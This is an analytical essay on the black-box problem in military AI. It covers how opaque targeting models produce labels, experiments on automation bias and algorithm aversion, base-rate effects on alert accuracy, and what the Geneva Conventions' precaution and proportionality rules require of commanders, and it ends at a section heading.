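# The Black-Box Problem in Military AI and Whether Retained Human Responsibility Answers It

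## What a black box is in a defence system

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Many of the AI systems that armed forces now use are black boxes. They sort satellite images, translate intercepted calls and rank possible targets, and often nobody, including the engineers who built them, can explain a particular result. Many defence policies respond with a principle of retained human responsibility, under which humans, never the machine, remain answerable for what they do with the system.

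An operator might watch drone footage with an image-recognition model that draws a box round a pickup truck and labels it "hostile", 95 per cent. Nicholas Carroll uses nearly this example in a February 2026 article for The Forge, a site of Australia's Department of Defence, writing in a personal capacity. The operator can see the truck, the label and the number, but not whether the label comes from the way the truck moved, the road it was on, or some accident of the training pictures. She still has to advise her commander, probably soon, and the 95 per cent does not help much because it comes from the same hidden calculation.

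Something close to this happened at Barisha, in Syria, in 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI in targeting, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, a labourer named Barakat, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Detecting a vehicle is less than judging it hostile, however, and an officer made the decision to strike.

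### From an image to a label

Modern image recognition mostly runs on neural networks, and the arithmetic inside one is simple. To the computer an image is a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. These numbers enter a first layer of units called neurons. Each neuron, as Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function σ, which acts as a kind of threshold:

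output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 0.8 and 0.2, with weights of 1.5 and −2 and a bias of 0.1. The total is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9. A common activation function leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron outputs 0.9. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, until the last layer produces a score for each possible label. The screen shows the label with the highest score. A large network may have millions of weights.

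Developers set those weights by training the network rather than picking them by hand. They choose the network's layout and a learning procedure, then supply images that people have labelled. A loss function measures how far each output is from the correct label; one common choice is the squared difference, (y − f(x))². The usual learning procedure, gradient descent, shifts the weights a little in whatever direction lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times. Developers then test the network on images they held back from training, and put it into service if it does well enough.

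No one writes down a reason at any point in this process. A reason for calling the truck hostile would refer to something about the truck, such as a gun mounted on the back, but the weight 1.5 does not refer to anything. It is used in processing every image, and its effect on any one of them depends on all the other weights. Networks do often form internal patterns that correspond to abstract features of the world, but as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, those patterns do not map neatly onto individual weights. The developers usually have the full list of weights and still cannot read an explanation from it. An inspector of older software could look for the rule that produced a result, but as Carroll observes, a network contains no line of the form "if X then do Y".

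Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing which real-world patterns the finished network encodes, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how training produced its weights. The course of training depends on the starting values, the data, and feedback in which each adjustment affects the next. Gradient descent works through these features, so engineers could not remove them without changing how the systems learn. Stein and Raidl therefore conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. Their argument concerns the learning process, so it bears only indirectly on the operator's question about one truck.

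### Where the opacity comes from

Size and learned structure are not the only causes of opacity. In 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell identified three sources: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy (described in Doboszewski and Elder, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026).

Complexity affects everyone who deals with the system, but technical illiteracy affects only some of them. An engineer may be able to examine a model that a targeting officer cannot. Secrecy can make even a simple system a black box. Doboszewski and Elder mention COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. Its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to follow, but outsiders cannot follow it because it is proprietary.

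Military systems tend to have two layers of secrecy, the supplier's and the state's. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) notes that governments guard these systems closely, with some reason, because an adversary who knows how a model works may find ways to poison its data. She adds that forces in Ukraine have used commercial off-the-shelf tools, which may reach the battlefield without adequate testing for defence use. State secrecy can last for years. Maven's role in the Barisha strike became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, so for seven years the public could not ask how the software had contributed.

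Frequent retraining adds another difficulty. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a model within months or weeks, so a new version replaces the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. What an operator has learned about the old version's behaviour may not apply to the new one.

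These sources call for different remedies. A contract can oblige a supplier to open its files, courses can make officers more literate, and a ministry can slow down the release of new versions, but none of these measures addresses complexity. A ministry that obtains every weight and line of code has overcome secrecy but still cannot explain why the system labelled the truck as it did.

Wood and Rebera call a system opaque in practice when people could understand it with more skill or time. They call it opaque in principle when no human, whether user or developer, can understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that people can identify, or because it rewrites its own program during operation. They consider virtually all models trained on large datasets opaque in both ways.

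The distinction is less firm than it sounds. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose analysis Zednik builds on, treats opacity as relative to a particular person at a particular time. Even his strictest category, essential opacity, covers what a person cannot find out with limited time, money and computing power, so what falls into it changes as tools improve. The distinction hardly matters to the operator with the truck, who has minutes at most, but it matters a good deal to an inquiry with a year and a team of engineers.

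### Explainability, predictability and traceability

Debates about military AI often use "transparency" to refer to several different qualities. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, combines two of them when it says that AI should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

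Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a true and usable account of why a system produced a particular output. It lets the operator compare the system's grounds with what she knows. If the label rests on the truck having stopped beside a weapons store, and she knows that the building next door is a bakery, she can discount the label. The list of weights is true but doesn't help her do this, and a neat story about the truck might be usable but false. According to Marijan, an explanation need not capture every calculation, as long as it conveys how the system arrives at its decisions.

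Predictability is the degree to which a person can foresee what a system will do in given conditions, whether or not they know why. It lets a commander decide where to use the system. For example, a commander who knows that a model performs badly in snow can avoid using it there without knowing the cause.

Traceability means keeping the records (data, design choices, versions, logs) that let people audit the system and its use later. A log might show that version 14 gave the truck a score of 0.95 at 02:13 and that a certain officer saw the score, but it would not show why the score was 0.95.

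### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The harm an opaque output can do depends on how it is used. A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions, such as striking a particular target, to a human who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when it at first relied on decision trees that people wrote by hand. Machine learning now does much of that work. The best-known military example is Israel's Lavender, which reporters know mainly from interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to the analysts, Lavender gives each person in a database a risk score based on data such as phone records, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags the people with the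 highest scores for possible attack.

Autonomous weapons have existed for decades, and the early ones were comparatively simple and constrained. Wood and colleagues cite the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy, both of which attack radar installations. A weapon that homes in on a certain kind of radar signal follows a rule that its designers can state in a sentence. It may still hit the wrong target, but the reason can be understood. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without being opaque, and much of the worry about autonomous weapons concerns newer designs that are both. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, for example, carries an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of film, and doubt whether it is enough. Some Ukrainian firms sell modules that take over a drone's final approach when jamming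 cuts the link to its pilot.

Wood and Rebera illustrate what the human adds with an example in which an opaque model flags an unarmed person as a threat. In a decision-support system, a human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and corrects the error. In an autonomous weapon, the same error could lead to an attack that nobody can stop. The users could not have guarded against it by restricting where they sent the weapon, because they did not know which mistakes to expect.

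The contrast is sound, but the example favours decision support because the reviewer can see for herself that the person carries no weapon. Hostility is not visible in that way. An operator who looks again at the pickup truck sees a pickup truck, so her review adds little to the label unless she has another source of information. At Barisha, too, there was a human between the detection and the strike.

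These systems have recently begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots. The main example is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir product at the centre of Project Maven, which combines many data streams in one display. Officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said US forces relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in March that Maven incorporated Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and that the US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had said humans would always make the final decisions.

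How much the language model contributed is uncertain. The Decoder relayed a Washington Post report that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) disputes the common assumption that Claude was the main driver of targeting and treats Maven as more important. Claude's clearest function, as Al-Monitor (2026) described it, was to let users ask Maven questions in ordinary language. By April that arrangement was ending, after a dispute over Anthropic's demand that the military not use its model for fully automated strikes.

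Maven's use has continued to spread. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. A month later, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

The important change for opacity is that a language model can give the operator a fluent paragraph of reasons along with a label, whereas an image model gives her only the label. Wood and colleagues list such narrative explanations among the uses that vendors advertise. The paragraph comes from a second network that is as hard to interpret as the first.

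### What people want an explanation for

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, sets out the dispute as ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). They include whether good test results are enough when the system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons and could reach a disastrous answer the same way, and whether an unexplained output taints the human decision that relies on it. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with higher thresholds for graver uses. He also thinks commanders may generally assume they can lawfully use what the state issues to them, within its stated limits.

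Doboszewski and Elder, who write about astronomy, go further and argue that scientists can establish the reliability of an opaque method without understanding its inner workings, provided that other methods independently check the results. The operator with the truck often cannot wait for such checks, as astronomers can. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) stresses that weapons pose a difficulty of their own, because uncertainty about how a weapon functions can affect which uses of it are permissible.

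Retained human responsibility is a different kind of answer to the black-box problem, because it makes someone accountable for the system's results without explaining how the system produced them. Whether this is enough depends on what an explanation was supposed to achieve. People expect explanations to serve four purposes.

The first is to help people trust a system as much as it deserves in the case at hand. Manson's history of Maven, as described in a Lawfare review, shows why this is hard. The early detections were wrong more than half the time, yet during one live raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Operators would have made serious mistakes by either accepting or ignoring every detection, and Carroll describes both tendencies among users of automated systems.

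An explanation may also help someone catch an error in a single output before acting on it, though they may have only seconds to do so. Carroll imagines a display that lists what contributed to the label, such as movement patterns, radio emissions and recent locations. An operator who recognises the radio emissions as an ambulance service's could then stop the process.

The commander then has to justify the decision to superiors, political leaders and the public. Saying "The system gave it 95 per cent" is not enough, because that is a fact about the system and a justification for striking the truck has to include facts about the truck.

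The fourth job is to support an investigation afterwards. Boothby grants that human decision-makers also err, but argues that people can identify, understand and learn from a human error, whereas they may not discover in time, or ever, what went wrong in an AI process. Investigators' needs differ from operators', as Zednik's account of the various people around a system would suggest. Investigators have months, so they can use an analysis far too slow and technical for someone watching a live feed. Those looking into Barisha would want to know what the software displayed, which version was running, and why it picked out that vehicle. Good records could answer the first two questions, but the third would need an explanation.

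## How opaque outputs affect operators' trust

An operator who cannot see why a system flagged a truck still has to decide whether to act on the flag. Researchers who study such decisions tend to define trust narrowly. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) defines it as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. People show this kind of trust through their actions, and they can have too much or too little of it.

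Trust is calibrated when operators rely on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the evidence favours the machine.

People have died both because operators trusted automation too much and because they trusted it too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed. Crews habitually defaulted to the automated settings, which made the errors more likely. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an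 Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of aversion to automation. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

### Why opacity pushes trust both ways

An image model that labels a truck hostile doesn't give the operator a reason she can assess. When a human analyst makes the same call, the operator can ask why, and rely on the analyst more or less depending on whether the answer is good (the truck left a weapons store ten minutes ago) or poor.

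If a model correctly labels a truck hostile because of a movement pattern the operator missed, she may dismiss the label as a glitch. If the label is wrong because the model relied on a coincidental pattern in its training images, she may accept it because the system is usually right. Her screen looks the same in both cases, so she decides based on other things, such as what her trainers said about the system, how sure she is of what she sees, or how rushed her commander is. Lushenko describes using such systems as a leap of faith.

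Opacity also matters when the system does not flag a vehicle. Kahn and colleagues, following earlier research, divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. An alert at least directs the operator's attention to a truck. Without one, she has little reason to look and cannot tell whether the model classed the truck as harmless or did not detect it.

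### Four dimensions of trust

"Can I trust this system?" combines several questions. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people use words related to trust and found that the words fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, which is what people mostly look for in machines, and the last two make up moral trust, which matters more between people. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* applies these four dimensions to an opaque AI used for targeting, and the results differ considerably between them.

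Capability is whether the system can do the task at all. Opacity hardly hinders testers in judging this. If a model correctly sorts a thousand pictures of known vehicles, they can tell it is capable without looking inside it.

A system is reliable if it does the task consistently and in varied conditions. Testers can establish this too, but only for the conditions they try. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* argues that the more test conditions a system passes without failing, the more reliable people may judge it. That seems right, but nobody knows which features of the picture the model relies on, so nobody knows which new conditions matter. For example, a new colour of paint might make the system fail even if a change of season made no difference.

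A system could capably and reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without ever taking account of nearby civilians. A less dependable system might deserve more trust on ethical grounds if it strikes less often because its designers built in safeguards against collateral damage. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* suggests that people could reasonably call an opaque system ethical if it always held back when targets were unclear or when it would probably harm many civilians. But they would be judging it only by its restraint, without knowing the cause. The system might hold back because there are civilians in the street, or because crowded streets happened to look blurred in its training images. Its behaviour would be the same in either case until it encountered a crowded street in good light, where a system that had learned to respond to blur might strike.

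Sincerity is the hardest of the four kinds of trust to apply to an opaque system. A person is sincere when what they say matches what they think, but an image model that prints a label has no opinion for the label to match. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* claims that opaque systems can achieve at least three of the four kinds, and its example leaves out sincerity. The paper also suggests that users may trust a system more if it offers no explanations, because they can take the silence as an honest sign that they must judge for themselves. If a language model adds reasons to the label, the operator has to ask whether those reasons actually produced it. Without such reasons, the sincerity that matters to her is that of people, such as a supplier who is frank about how often the system raises false alarms.

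The four do not combine into a single score. A peacekeeping force may find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy for its purposes, while an army fighting another army may trust the same drone completely.

### Why 98 per cent accuracy does not settle one alert

A good record can mislead operators even about a system's performance. Suppose a system watches 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile. It detects 95 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It therefore raises 95 true alerts and 198 false ones, misses 5 hostile vehicles, and correctly leaves 9,702 harmless ones alone.

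The system has classified 95 + 9,702 = 9,797 vehicles correctly, or about 98 per cent. But of the 293 alerts on the operator's screen, only 95, or 32 per cent, concern a hostile vehicle.

Both figures are correct. The 98 per cent is an average over all 10,000 vehicles, nearly all of which were harmless and rightly ignored by the system. The operator needs to know how often the system is right about the vehicles it flags. A device that never raised an alert would score 99 per cent on the same vehicles, since it would be wrong only about the 100 hostile ones.

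The value of an alert also depends on where the system is used. In the table, the two error rates stay the same and only the number of hostile vehicles changes.

| Hostile vehicles in 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Overall accuracy | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 98.0% | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 190 | 97.9% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 97.7% | 84% |

Overall accuracy falls slightly, even though the chance that an alert is true rises from about one in three to five in six. An operator who learned to trust the system near a front line, where hostile vehicles are common, would trust it far too much on a road used mostly by farmers.

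In the first row, a blanket policy does not help the operator. If she acts on every alert, she treats 198 harmless vehicles as hostile, and if she ignores every alert, she lets 95 hostile ones pass. She could give each alert a 32 per cent chance of being true, which would be calibrated on average, but she must still decide whether to strike. To do that she has to tell the true alerts from the false ones, and they all look alike.

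Independent evidence can help operators distinguish hostile vehicles from harmless ones among those the system flags. Suppose radio intercepts are positive ten times as often for hostile vehicles as for harmless ones, including among flagged vehicles. A positive intercept for a flagged truck would then raise the odds that it is hostile from 95:198 to 950:198, a probability of about 83 per cent.

The confidence score beside the label might also help, but only if someone has checked its accuracy. A score of 95 per cent is accurate if about 95 in every 100 vehicles with that score turn out to be hostile. The way a network produces scores does not guarantee this, and scores that were accurate in one region may not be accurate where hostile vehicles are rarer.

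### Experiments with the public

Several research groups have measured how people rely on advice whose basis they cannot see. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming numbers. The experimenters had participants play a drone operator and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

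When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 people, and 67.3 per cent of the time in the second, which had 423 and ran online. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 65.0 per cent in the second, but accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent after disagreement. Agreement raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the robot had no basis for its answers. Whether the machine looked human made little difference. People reversed 65.1 per cent of the time even when a plain device showed its verdict in a text box.

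Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust, and their participants did end up worse off, but it is less clear that they were foolish to defer. The symbol was no longer on the image, so they had to rely on memory, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. The robot disagreed with them in about six of twelve trials, which was only weak evidence that it was guessing, since someone who is right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time in about four. Participants also changed their answers mostly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who reversed had an average initial confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers.

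Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger and calmer study, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which these features were partly or wholly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, made the advice right or wrong at random, and recorded whether participants switched their answers.

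People switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With other factors held constant, the estimated rate of switching to follow an AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate it. People who got every practice round right switched on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

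A calibrated person should switch when the advice is correct, however, so switching is not the same as automation bias. The drop at the top of the curve also depends on fairly few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that ran up to about 0.9.

### Experiments with cadets and serving personnel

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, the modelled rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets were much better at the task, with 77 per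 cent right in practice against the public's 52 per cent, but the difference in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, in 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, and conclude that aversion is more common than bias. This conclusion is much less secure. The cadets' 516 trials roughly match the number of easier rounds with an AI adviser, so they apparently include rounds in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer and left nothing to change. The researchers also say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

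Australian officer cadets paid even less attention to the machine. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed them video clips in which a stranger approaches a soldier and produces either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Cadets controlled a crosshair with a mouse and chose whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct label of the kind image-recognition software produces, some a wrong label, and some none. The labels made no significant difference among the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear, so they blurred them and tested 27 other cadets, but again found no significant difference.

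Wrong labels did no measurable harm, but the cadets needed help and correct labels did not measurably provide it. The fitted model implies that when the stranger in the first set of clips was holding a camera, cadets chose correctly only about 29 per cent of the time with clear pictures and 14 per cent with blurred ones, which means they usually shot him. With only 27 people in the blurred round, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

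The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, but more detailed information closed the gap.

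This study is the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends, and Shereshevsky is right to criticize legal scholars for often repeating that assumption without testing it. But it shows only that people deferred less to the machine than to a human officer, and they may have deferred too much to both. Caution about an unexplained recommendation that might kill many civilians is also not obviously a bias. We would need to know how often the recommendations were right before calling it one. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

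Cadets may also take moral advice from a machine. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US cadets work for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. Each cadet then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians. About half of each group changed their answer (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

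The robot had about as much moral influence on the cadets as a person did, although it had no better claim to be ethical than any other machine. However, the study had no group without an adviser, and some cadets may have been responding to the argument itself and would have done the same if they had read it on paper.

### How far the results carry over

Some of the disagreement between these experiments comes from differences in what participants could check for themselves. In the drone simulation, they could no longer see the symbol that settled the matter, and they deferred to the system most of the time. In the Australian clips, they could watch the stranger's hands, and the labels had little effect. The aircraft task falls between the two. If this is right, operators will rely on an opaque system most when they have the least evidence of their own, which is also when the system is most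 useful and its mistakes are hardest to catch.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults were suitable test subjects because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there was no reason to expect them to differ from the public. The West Point results suggest that they do differ, and that lay samples overstate how often soldiers would accept a wrong answer. The comparison is limited because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and because cadets in their early twenties are not experienced targeting officers. Kahn and colleagues cannot say whether training caused the difference. Holbrook and colleagues state that their drone simulation does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with military personnel.

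In other respects, the experiments may make people look more careful than they would be at work. The advice in the drone and aircraft studies was wrong about half the time. A system in service should be right far more often, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. A twelve-minute session, the median at West Point, cannot produce the habits of someone who has watched a system be right for six months. The aircraft studies also could not measure errors of omission. Participants answered alone, whereas an officer works under standing orders that may specify how far to rely on the software. Only the record of real wars can show how carefully officers have reviewed machine-nominated targets in them.

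### Trust without explanation

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* argues that trust does not require transparency and arguably never has. We trust colleagues without seeing into their minds. Pilots come to trust an aircraft, and a tank commander can sense that something is wrong with a vehicle without being able to say how they know. On this view, people learn to predict a system by using it regularly and picking up many small cues, much as a handler gets to know a dog. Technical knowledge alone cannot replace that experience.

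The operator also does not have to do all the learning herself. Horowitz and Kahn use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust, which grows out of acquaintance with a particular actor, and confidence, which comes from norms and institutions. An operator can have confidence in a model she has never used because she has confidence in the people who tested it.

Officers do seem to think this way. Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, varying several features of an imagined AI at once to see how each affected their trust. They trusted it more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, when humans kept some control, and when there was international oversight. The West Point cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing (8.5 per cent against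 4.6). The description made almost no difference to the public.

The West Point experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of how they described the adviser, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but it had no bearing on accuracy. Such confidence is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and an operator usually cannot inspect that testing either.

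Familiarity with a system helps an operator judge when to trust it only if she finds out whether its outputs were correct. A pilot finds out within seconds whether the aircraft has responded as expected, and does so thousands of times. An operator who recommends a strike on a truck may never learn who was in it, and if nobody tells her about the false alerts, she will get used to the system without getting better at judging it. The system must also stay the same long enough for her to learn how it behaves, which frequent retraining prevents, and she must keep using it in similar surroundings.

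The argument from familiarity is strong where these conditions hold. A crew whose radar software predicts where incoming shells will land can check each prediction against the actual impact, and so learn when to trust the software without knowing how it works. When the judgment is whether a stranger in a pickup truck is hostile, operators seldom find out whether it was right, especially if the truck has been destroyed.

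## What opacity does to legal and moral accountability

People planning a strike have legal duties to meet before anyone fires. Most of these duties appear in *Additional Protocol I* (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, and many also bind states that have not joined the treaty, as customary law. The treaty's articles on attacks do not mention explanation. Article 57 requires feasible checks and precautions, not an account of how the weapon works, although *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) cites it for the claim that the law requires people to be able to predict and explain a weapon's choices ahead of time. Whether a commander may act on an unexplained output therefore depends on what each duty requires the commander to know.

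### Duties before the attack

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a war to attack only military objectives. A truck, for example, is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Civilians may not be attacked except while they take a direct part in the fighting. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires them to treat that person as one.

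For some targets, a reliable label is all this rule requires. A tank is military by nature, so a commander whose model almost never mistakes anything else for a tank doesn't need to know whether it recognizes tanks by their turrets or their tracks. A pickup truck usually becomes military only through its use, which the label "hostile" doesn't specify. A civilian who delivered mortar rounds last month may be taking his children to school today. He would again be protected from attack, but a model that relies on last month's movements could still flag him. Scott Sullivan, a West Point professor, makes a similar point in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He thinks AI is most useful where a target's status makes it lawful to attack, and less useful for judging whether a civilian has joined the fighting.

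The treaty's rule on doubt counts against acting on a label alone. In the earlier worked example, only 32 per cent of alerts were true, so most of the flagged drivers were harmless. A positive radio intercept raised the figure to 83 per cent, but about one in six of the drivers flagged by both was still harmless. The treaty sets no percentage, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack.

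Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An operator cannot verify a system's label by rereading it. She needs other evidence, and to use that evidence properly she needs to know which data went into the label. The intercept raised the odds only because it still separated hostile from harmless vehicles among those already flagged. If the system had already used the intercept to produce the flag, she would be counting the same evidence twice.

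Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it. He is right about the information, but the commander doesn't usually need to know the weighting. With enough independent evidence, a commander can confirm, for example, that a truck is carrying a mortar.

These duties extend only to what is feasible, as Quéguiner also notes in his survey of precautions in attack. Algeria declared on joining the protocol that this means feasible with the information and means available at the time, according to the records of WIPO, a UN agency. A commander might therefore argue that he had no duty to seek an explanation because nobody could have obtained one. Taken alone, this argument would let a state reduce its duties by buying systems that nobody can explain. But the choice of means is itself one of the precautions,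 so the commander must also justify relying on this system on this road.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Expected harm is a forecast, so if software predicts that a bomb on a particular street will kill no more than two bystanders, and its past predictions have been accurate, a commander can use the figure without knowing how it was produced. Military advantage is different because it depends on what the commander is trying to achieve at the time. Sullivan cites Germany's position that it is impossible to calculate military advantage in the abstract, and fears that a system which weighed harm against advantage internally would take the judgment away from the commander. Even if the commander does the weighing himself, he will have difficulty if the system labels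 a truck a target without an explanation, because the value of destroying the truck depends on whether it holds a mortar or a man who once phoned a suspect.

Lawyers judge all these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, not by what later turned out to be true. In *Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A reasonable commander can rely on a tested instrument but would also want to know its limits.

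How this standard applies to AI recommendations is unsettled. An article published in 2026 by The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's model, with a confidence of 0.94, and has ninety seconds to authorise the strike. The legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not define the standard for such a case, and proposes questions for the legal officer to ask, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful and where the recommendation's data came from. Both questions can be answered without an explanation of the model, but ninety seconds may not be enough time to answer them.

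Long before any particular attack, Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review is mainly about reliability. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and van Engers note that the Yugoslavia tribunal treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. They add that the law does not require perfect accuracy and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful.

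Opacity makes the review harder because reviewers cannot list the situations in which the system will fail. An explanation could help them find its weaknesses and warn users. Kwik and van Engers cite the Patriot accidents of 2003, in which crews did not know what to guard against because designers had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses.

The scope of Article 36 is also unclear. Software that only recommends targets may or may not count as a means or method of warfare, and lawyers debate whether a retrained model needs a new review. The Cove article urges Australia to publish a rule on this. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can complete the testing that its lawful use depends on. Where that is true, a completed review gives a commander less assurance about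 a system.

### The comparison with intelligence nobody can inspect

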